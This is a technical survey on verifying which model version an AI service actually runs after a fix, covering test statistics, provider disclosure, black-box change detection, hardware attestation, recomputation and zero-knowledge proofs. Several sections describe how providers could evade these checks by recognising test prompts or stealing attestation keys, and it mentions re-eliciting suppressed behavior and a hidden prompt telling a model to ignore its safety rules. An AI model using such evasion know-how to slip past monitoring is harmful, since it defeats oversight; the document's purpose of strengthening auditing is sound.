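These results suggest that variants should include features of the original training data, such as its format, subject and typical instructions, as well as new wordings of the question. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they produce internal activity closer to what the training instruction produced. A lab with access to the model's internals could therefore rank thousands of candidate prompts by this similarity and test the closest first.

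Held-out tests can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected, but the lab has to decide when to stop looking. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 2,000 tests produce six such kinds, the chance is about 0.3%. The usual error margins for this estimate assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance, but someone who checks after every test may stop during a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. It also extends the method to imperfect judges and to test prompts that differ from real use.

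Repeated checks cause a similar problem when a lab monitors a live service. If fixed copies sometimes fail the test and the lab runs an independent check with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if no stale copies remain.

### What a clean result means

If fixed copies never fail and n independent tests find no failures, the lab can rearrange the formula to conclude with 95% confidence that the stale share of requests is below (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / r, or roughly 3 / (nr). After 373 clean tests, the limit is 0.8% if stale copies always fail (r = 100%). On a service with a million requests a day, up to 8,000 a day could still be reaching stale copies. If stale copies fail only 5% of the time, the limit rises to 16%. The lab therefore has to know r before it can interpret a clean result, which is another reason to keep an isolated copy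 of the old configuration.

More tests lower the limit but never bring it to zero. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean tests with r = 100%, and 600,000 with r = 5%. Similarly, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty that a disease is absent would require a perfect test on every individual, so a survey can only give a level of confidence for an assumed rate of infection.

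If fixed copies can also fail the test, the lab can't require zero failures. Veterinary researchers handle this by setting a cutoff for positive tests in advance. According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, if the number of positives is at or below the cutoff, they can state with, say, 95% confidence that the infection rate is below a chosen level.

A lab's claim should include the limit, the confidence level, the period, the parts of the service tested and the assumed value of r. For example, the lab could write, "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.8% of requests to our public API from December 1 to 3 reached a copy with the old behavior, assuming that such a copy always fails our test prompt." That claim doesn't cover the reserve region, customers' fine-tuned models or a contractor's forgotten server, because none of the test requests could have reached them.

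## What can outsiders tell from a model's answers and its documentation?

Engineers at a lab can send test prompts to a chosen copy and keep the old configuration for comparison. Customers, researchers and regulators usually can't do either, so they have to rely on what the provider publishes and on answers from the public service. The documentation rarely identifies which version produced an answer. Tests of the answers can detect very small changes in a model, but a change is only weak evidence that a particular fault is gone.

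### What providers publish

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It also covers seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, which run other companies' models. One person used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each developer. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

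| What the company makes public | Developers (out of nine) |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A snapshot that customers can keep using unchanged | 5 |
| Which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Safety-related changes, marked as such in release notes | 2 |
| The exact snapshot that a safety test used | 1, in part |
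| A way to match an API answer to a safety test | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to providing this information. It states that the tests used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

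An API answer usually includes a model name, but the provider writes that label. Outsiders can't check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the answer are the ones in the safety report. Chat apps are even harder to check. No developer with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. A user who reads that a lab has fixed a particular snapshot therefore can't tell whether the app runs it.

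The hosts did better on basic version information, but only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company could keep a perfect internal inventory and still score zero on matching answers to tests. The co-author checked the evidence but did not independently rescore the companies, so a second scorer might have scored some questions differently. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched archived pages, technical references and report appendices for counterexamples before accepting them.

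Outsiders who want to run their own tests may also face legal limits. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five prohibit using the service to develop competing products, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for testing in the public interest.

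*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reviews 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and finds that none published enough to connect a safety test to the service that customers use. The researchers also ran four small experiments on live services. One compared different hosts' versions of the model DeepSeek V3, and another repeated prompts for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behavior varied between hosts and over time. But because no provider had tied its service to a tested version, the researchers couldn't tell whether new weights, a new prompt or something else had caused the differences.

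### Comparing two sets of answers

When the documentation doesn't identify the version, outsiders can look for evidence in the answers. Most current methods build on model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to two services, or to one service on two dates, and compares the two sets of answers character by character. If the model is the same, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers within one set. If they are consistently less similar, the models or their settings probably differ.

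This approach works with any service that returns text, but it needs a lot of text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, ran it with 25 prompts, ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, checking one model this way every hour would cost $146 a year. They also tried it on models they had altered slightly. Model equality testing scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of altered from unaltered models.

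Model equality testing can also flag trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used it to compare Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service with their own copy, and it reported a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the detection rate fell to 21%.

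### Watching one service for changes

A cheaper method uses token probabilities. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few, called log probabilities or logprobs, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x" and request one token with its logprobs. The logprobs vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because other users' requests and different processors affect the arithmetic, so the researchers repeat the request and average each token's logprob. They then compare the averages from two periods and check how often randomly reshuffling the measurements between the periods produces a difference as large.

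Hourly checks with this method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, about a thousandth of the cost of model equality testing. The method scored 0.915 on the altered models and could detect a single step of further training.

Its main limit is that few services return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, where each endpoint is one model from one provider. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned logprobs.

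They also monitored 189 endpoints, most of them hourly for months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers had no independent record of what had happened, so they set a high threshold for counting a change. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

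### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes to a model without logprobs. The method uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two possible next words are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie and visibly changes the answers.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives each candidate word a score. If only two words have a realistic chance of being chosen and the first scores higher by g, its probability at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)). A small lead gives the first word a small advantage at a temperature of 1, but near zero even a tiny lead makes it almost certain to be chosen.

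Suppose an update raises the first word's lead by 0.05. The table shows how often the model chooses that word before and after the update.

| Lead before and after | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0.05 (a border input) | 50%, then 51.2% | 50%, then 99.3% |
| 2, then 2.05 (an ordinary prompt) | 88.1%, then 88.6% | Almost exactly 100% both times |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need thousands of answers to notice either change. At 0.01, the answers to the border input go from an even split to nearly the same word every time, but the answers to the ordinary prompt don't reveal a change.

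The researchers prove that this contrast becomes absolute as the temperature T approaches zero. With two words, their measure of how easily a tester can detect a small change d in the gap g simplifies to d² × p(1 − p) / T², where p is the first word's probability. For a tie, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so the measure grows without limit as T shrinks. For any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−g/T), faster than 1/T² grows, so the measure falls to zero.

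Exact ties should almost never occur in theory. In practice they are common enough to use, probably because computers round the scores and small fluctuations on the servers push near-ties one way or the other. A tester can therefore find border inputs by trial and error:

1. Send many one-token prompts to the service, three times each, at temperature zero. Keep those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with an even split has a 75% chance of showing both answers in three tries.
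2. Choose five of these prompts and send each one 50 times. Record how often each first word appears.
3. At each later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the new answers with the record.

The comparison measures distance on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no words in common). Three answers are too few to judge a single prompt. If the record shows an even split between two words and the model hasn't changed, all three answers will match a quarter of the time, giving a distance of 0.5. The other results give 0.17, so the average is 0.25. If the model now always chooses one of the two words, the distance is 0.5 every time. Averaging five prompts separates the two cases much better, because an unchanged model would give three matching answers on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

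In controlled trials on nine small models with public weights, hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year scored 0.9 at separating altered from unaltered models. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at about the same cost, even when the researchers ran it at temperature zero. Raising its score to 0.88 cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one on 102 of them (78%). They chose cheap endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the most expensive models, although an earlier search found dozens of border inputs for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method couldn't work on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first words it produced.

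Before that search, the researchers had monitored a different set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. They counted a change as lasting only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long, so a fault that engineers reversed within three days would not have counted.

Only one of the eight changes has direct confirmation. Together AI recorded in its public change log that on January 29, 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. The old name kept working, so a customer who didn't read the log could easily have missed the switch. Two more changes affected a DeepSeek model on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. They may have done something similar to Together AI, which had redirected the same model to a newer version on January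 23. The remaining five changes have no public explanation.

### Comparing a service with a reference

Monitoring can show that a service changed after a certain date, but not whether it was running the right model to begin with. A tester needs a reference to compare it with, such as a local copy of the model or the developer's own API.

The rank-based uniformity test uses a local copy of the model, so outsiders can apply it only to models with public weights. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester requests one answer from the service and generates 100 with the local copy. The tester scores every answer by how unlikely the local copy is to produce its words, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest, so the models differ if the ranks bunch together.

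Zhu and colleagues tried this test on services that mix a genuine model with an altered one. They averaged the detection rate over mixes ranging from no altered answers to all altered answers. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, 39% to 64% for models stored at 4-bit precision, and at most 13% for models stored at 8-bit precision. The test can detect a drastic change to a system prompt, but it would probably miss many smaller differences. In tests of the commercial services Nebius and Novita, a small Llama model behaved differently from the local copy.

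A difference like that may be legitimate, since honest hosts choose their own temperature, default system prompt and penalties for repeated words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for these choices in *API-TAIL*. Their method, from the company TokenRhythm, also requires the model's weights. The tester collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and calculates how surprising each answer is according to the genuine model. The tester then adjusts the assumed temperature to fit the whole batch, which accounts for many harmless differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still far too surprising. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the service fails the test if it has more than seven such answers.

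A test costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they claimed to, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a service answered 10% of requests with a different model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, the closest of these cases to a stale copy. When Qwen3.6-27B from one provider replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of requests, the detection rate was 33% for short answers and 69% for long ones. When the old release came from its developer's own platform, the rate for long answers never exceeded 7%, even with 400 prompts and a quarter of requests going to the old release. A copy that lacks only one fix may resemble the current version even more than the previous release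 does.

Fingerprints based on a model's knowledge need only the developer's API as a reference, so they also work for closed models. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask a model for obscure numbers, such as the boiling point of a rare chemical or the half-life of a drug. They keep the questions that the model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. When it is wrong, another model is likely to give the correct answer or make a different mistake. The tester then asks the suspect service the same questions and counts the answers that differ from the first model's.

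The genuine model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so the tester first has to measure how often this happens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions, and the model changed its answer on 1.3% of them. With a margin added for chance, a service that answers all 224 questions fails if about 7% or more of its answers don't match the genuine model's.

The method detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a provider money or effort, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Once the initial search for questions is done, one test costs 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fang and colleagues then tested resellers, which can save money by quietly supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Seven of 28 endpoints on six resellers' platforms failed, and six of those seven were advertised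 as Claude models.

The fingerprints also stayed reliable when Fang and colleagues changed the system prompt, the temperature and other settings. This helps a customer check whether a reseller is supplying the advertised model, but it is a drawback when checking for a behavior fix, because the fix may be a change to the system prompt. A model that has learned to refuse one kind of request will probably also give the same boiling points as before.

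### Why a detected change doesn't prove a repair

All these tests can detect a difference, but none can show whether it matters. In one of the 37 changes the monitor counted in the logprob study, the host's tokens looked different but their probabilities were the same. The model itself had probably not changed, and the likely cause was a superficial change in how the host converts tokens to text.

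For the medical chatbot that recommends a double dose, the result of a sensitive monitor and the state of the fault could combine in several ways:

| What the company does | Does the monitor show a change? | Is the bad advice gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model successfully | Very probably | Yes |
| Retrains it, but the fix works only in English | Very probably | Not in Portuguese |
| Moves the old configuration to different chips | Possibly | No |
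| Adds a classifier that blocks only the dangerous advice | Probably not | Yes |

The classifier would leave no trace in these tests because it never acts on a prompt like "x".

The tests are more useful for challenging a company's account than for confirming it. If a company announces that it has retrained a model, sensitive monitoring should detect a change, since even one step of training is often detectable. If it detects none, testers have good reason to ask whether the new weights have reached the copies that answered. A change within hours of the announcement is some evidence for the company's account, but the company could have changed something else at the same time.

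Better notices from providers would help outsiders connect a change in a model's answers to its cause. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose, within a fixed period, any change to system prompts, classifiers, routing and similar components. Outsiders would still need to test for the fault directly.

### How a published reference would help

A lab could make these tests much more useful by publishing a reference for the fixed version. It would thoroughly test one exact configuration, report whether the fault still occurs, and give outsiders something to compare with the live service. For a model with public weights, that could be the weights and serving settings. For a closed model, it could be an endpoint the lab promises not to change, or a record of the model's logprobs on selected prompts. If the tested configuration is free of the fault and the live service closely matches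 it, outsiders have reason to believe the service is free of the fault too.

A reference for the old version would also help. A lab that has both versions can search for short prompts that the old version reliably answers with one first word and the fixed version with another. A single answer would then indicate which version produced it. This is especially useful when a stale copy shows the fault only occasionally. If the fix is a classifier, however, the prompt would have to trigger it.

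One reference may not be enough for every host or type of chip. Chauvin and colleagues found that if a prompt is a border input on one provider's endpoint, its odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model are 2.4 times higher than for other prompts. That match is far from reliable, so a lab that runs its model on several kinds of chip would probably need to record a reference on each.

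Replicate identifies deployments by hash and keeps old versions available under those hashes, which already gives outsiders part of what they need. A researcher can test a version, write down its hash and check months later that the service still reports the same hash. But Replicate supplies the hash, so the researcher has to trust that it matches the copy answering the queries.

### Mixed routing and dishonest providers

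A reference is much less useful if only a small share of requests reach stale copies. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions detected a cheap substitute 95% of the time only if it answered at least 15% to 34% of requests. For substitutes of a similar class, the minimum was 22% to 55%. Mei and colleagues' method can detect smaller shares, but when the previous Qwen release, served by an outside provider, answered 5% of requests, 200 prompts detected it at most 19% of the time.

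When Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests, a daily check that sends five border inputs three times each would have had about an 11% chance of reaching an affected server. Even then, one unusual answer out of 15 would hardly have changed the average. Sticky routing could make detection even less likely.

These problems can arise at an honest company, but a dishonest provider could also recognize the tests and send them to the fixed version while other users get the old one. One-letter prompts that request a single token are easy to spot, and a provider could store the expected logprobs and return them. Providers can also make such tests more expensive, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although its own API still allowed one.

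Tests that look like normal use are harder for a provider to evade. Zhu and colleagues take their prompts from real conversations and send each one only once. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions for every test and reword them. But Zhu and colleagues have not tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and Fang and colleagues don't claim that theirs works against a provider that recognizes every question.

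Publishing the test prompts with a reference makes cheating easier, because a provider can prepare the expected answers. A lab could publish some prompts for anyone to use and give others only to auditors, who would replace them after each test. If a service matched the reference on the public prompts but not on the private ones, the auditors would have good reason to suspect that the provider was handling the public prompts differently.

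## Can hardware or cryptography prove which model is running?

A provider can put any version name in its answers, and a dishonest one can learn to recognize test prompts. Hardware and cryptography offer evidence that is harder to fake. A server's processor can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, a verifier can recompute some of the server's answers, or the provider can prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights. These methods cover only copies that take part in the checks, so they can miss a forgotten copy.

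### How remote attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what software or data a machine has loaded. In remote attestation, another computer checks the statement. The method depends on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read or alter the program inside. Suppose a hospital wants to check server D, one of the four servers behind the medical chatbot:

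1. As server D starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it is loading. This hash is the measurement.
2. The hospital's program sends server D a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the challenge together with a private key. The manufacturer's certificates confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The hospital's program checks the certificates and the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, and compares the measurement with the value that the lab published for the fixed configuration.

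Without the challenge, a server that had gone back to the old version could pass by replaying a statement from before the rollback.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which produce their own reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a setup in which the verifier checks reports from both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU. *C8s* (2026) presents a version of Kubernetes that combines the two reports for each machine in a cluster. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's report lets a verifier confirm that the chip is genuine, its protected mode is on, and its driver and firmware match NVIDIA's reference values. A GPU running the old weights would pass the same checks, so the processor's measurement has to cover the model.

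### What the measurement leaves out

The measurement normally covers the software a server loads at launch. Weights and prompts are often loaded later, from a disk or a database, so a server missing a fix to either can produce the same measurement as one that has it.

| Part of the configuration | How attestation can cover it | How it gets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The measured software contains the approved hash and rejects any other weights | The software loads whatever file is at a storage address |
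| System prompt | The prompt is part of the measured software | An app or database supplies it after launch |
| Safety classifier | The classifier's server produces its own attestation | The verifier checks only the model's server |
| Serving code | The measured software includes all of it | Operators can add code to a running server |

Suppose server D still holds the old prompt. If the prompt is part of the measured software, server D produces the old measurement and the hospital's check fails. If the prompt comes from a database, all four servers produce the same measurement and the check passes. Swapping weights in a running server also goes undetected, because the launch measurement stays the same.

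Putting everything in the measured software makes it harder to change a system prompt within minutes when something goes wrong, because each edit becomes a new release with a new published value.

The verifier also needs a reason to believe that the published value belongs to the fixed model. A signature on the original model doesn't cover quantized weights. Someone could repeat the quantization and compare the hashes, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) finds that the results match only if both parties use the same settings. For llama.cpp, a popular tool for running models, one compiler flag removed the differences between the platforms the study tested, but it was not the default as of September 2026. The study recommends that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of the exact inputs and settings.

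### Apple's and Google's systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple built it to keep users' data private, even from its own staff, but its security checks also identify the software that handles each request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log that lists the measurements of all code running on the service. The log is append-only, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it so that researchers can inspect it.

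The model files have the same integrity protection as the code. But the device sends the prompt, the choice of model and some settings in each request. If the fault were in instructions that the device adds to the prompt, Apple would have to correct the software on the device, and a server's attestation wouldn't show whether Apple had done so.

An append-only log keeps faulty releases as well as corrected ones. A device that accepted every listed release would also accept a server still running a faulty one, so it would need another rule, such as a minimum version. A log is more useful for exposing secret versions, because an operator can't give one customer a special build without leaving a public record. Google uses this argument for its ledger of Android apps. If an app that Google signed and released after May 1, 2026 is missing from the ledger, Google did not intend to release it.

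In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Not all the protections were in place at first, because Apple planned to phase them in over the summer.

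Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on Google's TPU chips. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed it for Google on behalf of the security company NCC Group. They report that the user's device doesn't check the first server's attestation directly. It encrypts the request with a public key, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, Google's central controller, which issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

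After a fix, this arrangement would presumably let Google cut off servers still running the old version by removing that version from Borg Prime's approved values, without updating any phones. The tokens also expire, so a server that had passed earlier would eventually need a new one.

The disadvantage is that outsiders have to rely on Google. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for example by having Borg Prime authorize a modified server. In the same way, Google could approve a server that lacked a fix. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that Google publishes hashes of the service's application binaries (compiled programs) before they handle any traffic. Outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, although this was planned. The published hashes might not reveal a change to only the weights.

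A verifier may need to check several servers for one answer. In Google's service, for example, a separate group of servers called the AI Safety Modules filters the model's response. If Google fixed a fault in those servers, an attestation from the model's server would not show whether the fix was in place. Google attests the filtering servers too, so a complete check could include them.

Other companies are adopting similar methods. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the serving software for its protected service so that auditors can examine it. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx, which Google announced in November 2026 for protected AI work. Some customers will be able to run it in their own data centers, but Google had not yet published key security details.

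### What protection costs

Running a model in protected mode can reduce throughput only slightly. Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured service on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput. Standard serving software with unsuitable settings lost 30% to 40%, and training lost 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they tested each setup with and without protection on the same machine. They did not measure how long attestation or a protected start-up takes.

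Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting communication between chips. Each instruction the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions for each step of writing an answer, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one package reduced that to 1.04 times.

Protection also makes some faults harder to investigate, because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in this mode to prevent leaks. And it can delay a fix that requires new weights. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which swapping models took longer with protection on.

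### How an attacker can fake an attestation

Attackers can use a method called TEE.fail to steal the keys that attestation relies on. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and analyzed the data passing between them. They extracted secret keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can run a model on an unprotected GPU and still pass NVIDIA's checks. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix.

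TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. A company that runs its own data center always has that access, unlike a hacker on the internet. Attestation is therefore good evidence that no honest mistake occurred, such as a server missing an update, but weaker evidence that the operator isn't deceiving its customers. Apple's use of two independent vendors makes such deception harder for the components it covers, because a key stolen from one vendor's chip would not be enough. *PAL\*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of large models, excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

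Another weakness lets an attacker redirect a client's connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client verifies a genuine server but then sends its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. In such an attack, a client could verify a fixed copy of a model but get its answers from an outdated one.

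### Recomputing a sample of answers

A verifier can run the approved model itself and check whether it would have given the same answers, without relying on the server's hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a method that needs only the prompt, the answer and the seed, a number that determines the server's random choices as it generates the answer.

For each possible next token i, the server computes

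zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise that the seed determines. The server chooses the token with the highest z. The verifier then works through these steps:

1. It feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the approved model in a single pass, which gives ℓ for every position in the answer.
2. It uses the seed to recreate the noise and finds the token that the approved model would have chosen at each position.
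3. If that token matches the one in the answer, it records zero. Otherwise, it subtracts the z of the token in the answer from the z of its own choice and records the difference, up to a fixed maximum.
4. It averages these numbers over many tokens and compares the result with the range that correct copies produce.

If the verifier's choice has a z of 5.02 and the token in the answer has a z of 5.01, rounding could easily explain the 0.01 gap. A gap of 3 suggests a different model or different settings. More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider and verifier both used the correct configuration.

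A model can read a finished answer faster than it can write one, because it can process all the tokens at once. Checking 1% of answers should therefore add less than 1% to the service's computing needs. The lab must keep the prompts, answers and seeds until it has checked them, which may conflict with its privacy rules. It could send its own test prompts instead, or run the comparison automatically so that no employee reads users' conversations.

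Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on three models with between 8 billion and 30 billion weights. They changed the configuration and measured how well the method separated altered from correct copies, considering only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. For copies changed to 4-bit weights, the score was above 0.999 (where 1 is perfect) after 300 tokens. Detecting lower precision in the model's stored prompt computations usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

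Smaller changes were harder to detect when the correct copies ran on a mixture of hardware. For the largest of the three models, the method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely candidates. Both became detectable when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, which suggests that the method might catch token-selection faults like Anthropic's compiler bug under those conditions.

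A 1% false-alarm rate is also high for a large fleet. A lab checking 130 correct copies would expect about one false alarm per round, so it would need to retest any copy that failed.

Some methods compare the model's internal values instead of its tokens. TOPLOC, an earlier system, records the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, and the verifier recomputes them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it uses one threshold for all models. When they fitted thresholds to each model, it detected 4-bit weights after a few tokens. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods. In the hardest comparison, it sent 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC sent 32 for the same accuracy. *VeriLLM* (2025) proposes dividing the work among several verifiers, each of which recomputes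 part of the model and compares its internal values.

A dishonest provider could defeat a check of internal values by writing an answer with the old model, feeding the finished text through the new one, and submitting the new model's internal values. They would match perfectly, because they show only that the new model has processed the text. The seed method avoids this weakness because the provider would also have to explain why the old model's tokens differ from the ones the new model would have chosen with the known seed.

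The main experiments changed precision, temperature, seeds and sampling but kept the trained model the same, so they did not test for a stale checkpoint. If a fix changes only a few rare answers, the old and new versions may choose the same tokens almost everywhere else, and the remaining differences could be smaller than the usual variation between chips. A lab with both checkpoints could take prompts on which they are known to differ, recompute each answer with both, and see which fits better. The same comparison could detect an old system prompt, because the verifier supplies the approved prompt when it recomputes the answer. To check a separate safety classifier, the verifier would have to run the classifier as well.

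### Why the same request can produce different answers

Recomputation is harder because a model often gives different answers to the same request, even with the temperature at zero. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs on a GPU did not exactly match the first run.

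This happens because computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. The order also varies between chips and software versions. A different order usually changes the totals only slightly, but as with border inputs, a slight change can decide between two words that are almost tied, and that choice affects every later word. Some models also divide their work among groups of weights called experts, and other users' requests can affect which experts process a given word.

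Operators can remove most of this variation on one type of chip by using code that always adds numbers in the same order, however busy the server is. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both offer this option. It slows the server, which can no longer choose the fastest order for its current load. *LLM-42* proposes instead that the server write at normal speed, check the result with a repeatable calculation, and go back to rewrite words if the two disagree. The checks and any rewriting add work for the server.

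If answers are repeatable, a verifier needs only one run. If even one token differs from the server's answer, the server did not use the approved model and settings. This works only if the verifier has the same type of chip and software as the server, so a lab that uses several kinds of chip would need a verifier for each.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation requires a verifier with access to the weights, which labs usually keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof would let a hospital check an answer without seeing the weights. The lab first publishes a commitment, a short value that is tied to those exact weights but doesn't reveal them. For each answer, it then proves that running those weights on the given input produces that output. *NanoZK* (2026) does this one layer at a time, and the verifier first checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model.

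A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer's keys, so stealing a processor's keys would not help someone forge it. But the proof takes a long time to produce, because the prover has to turn every step of the model's calculation into equations, and some steps are especially slow to prove. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how someone trained a model, the step that turns attention scores into proportions took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion weights.

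*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) also reports timings for small models on ordinary processors, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports them for an existing system called zkLLM. The hardware and the amount of work differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Model | What the proof covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
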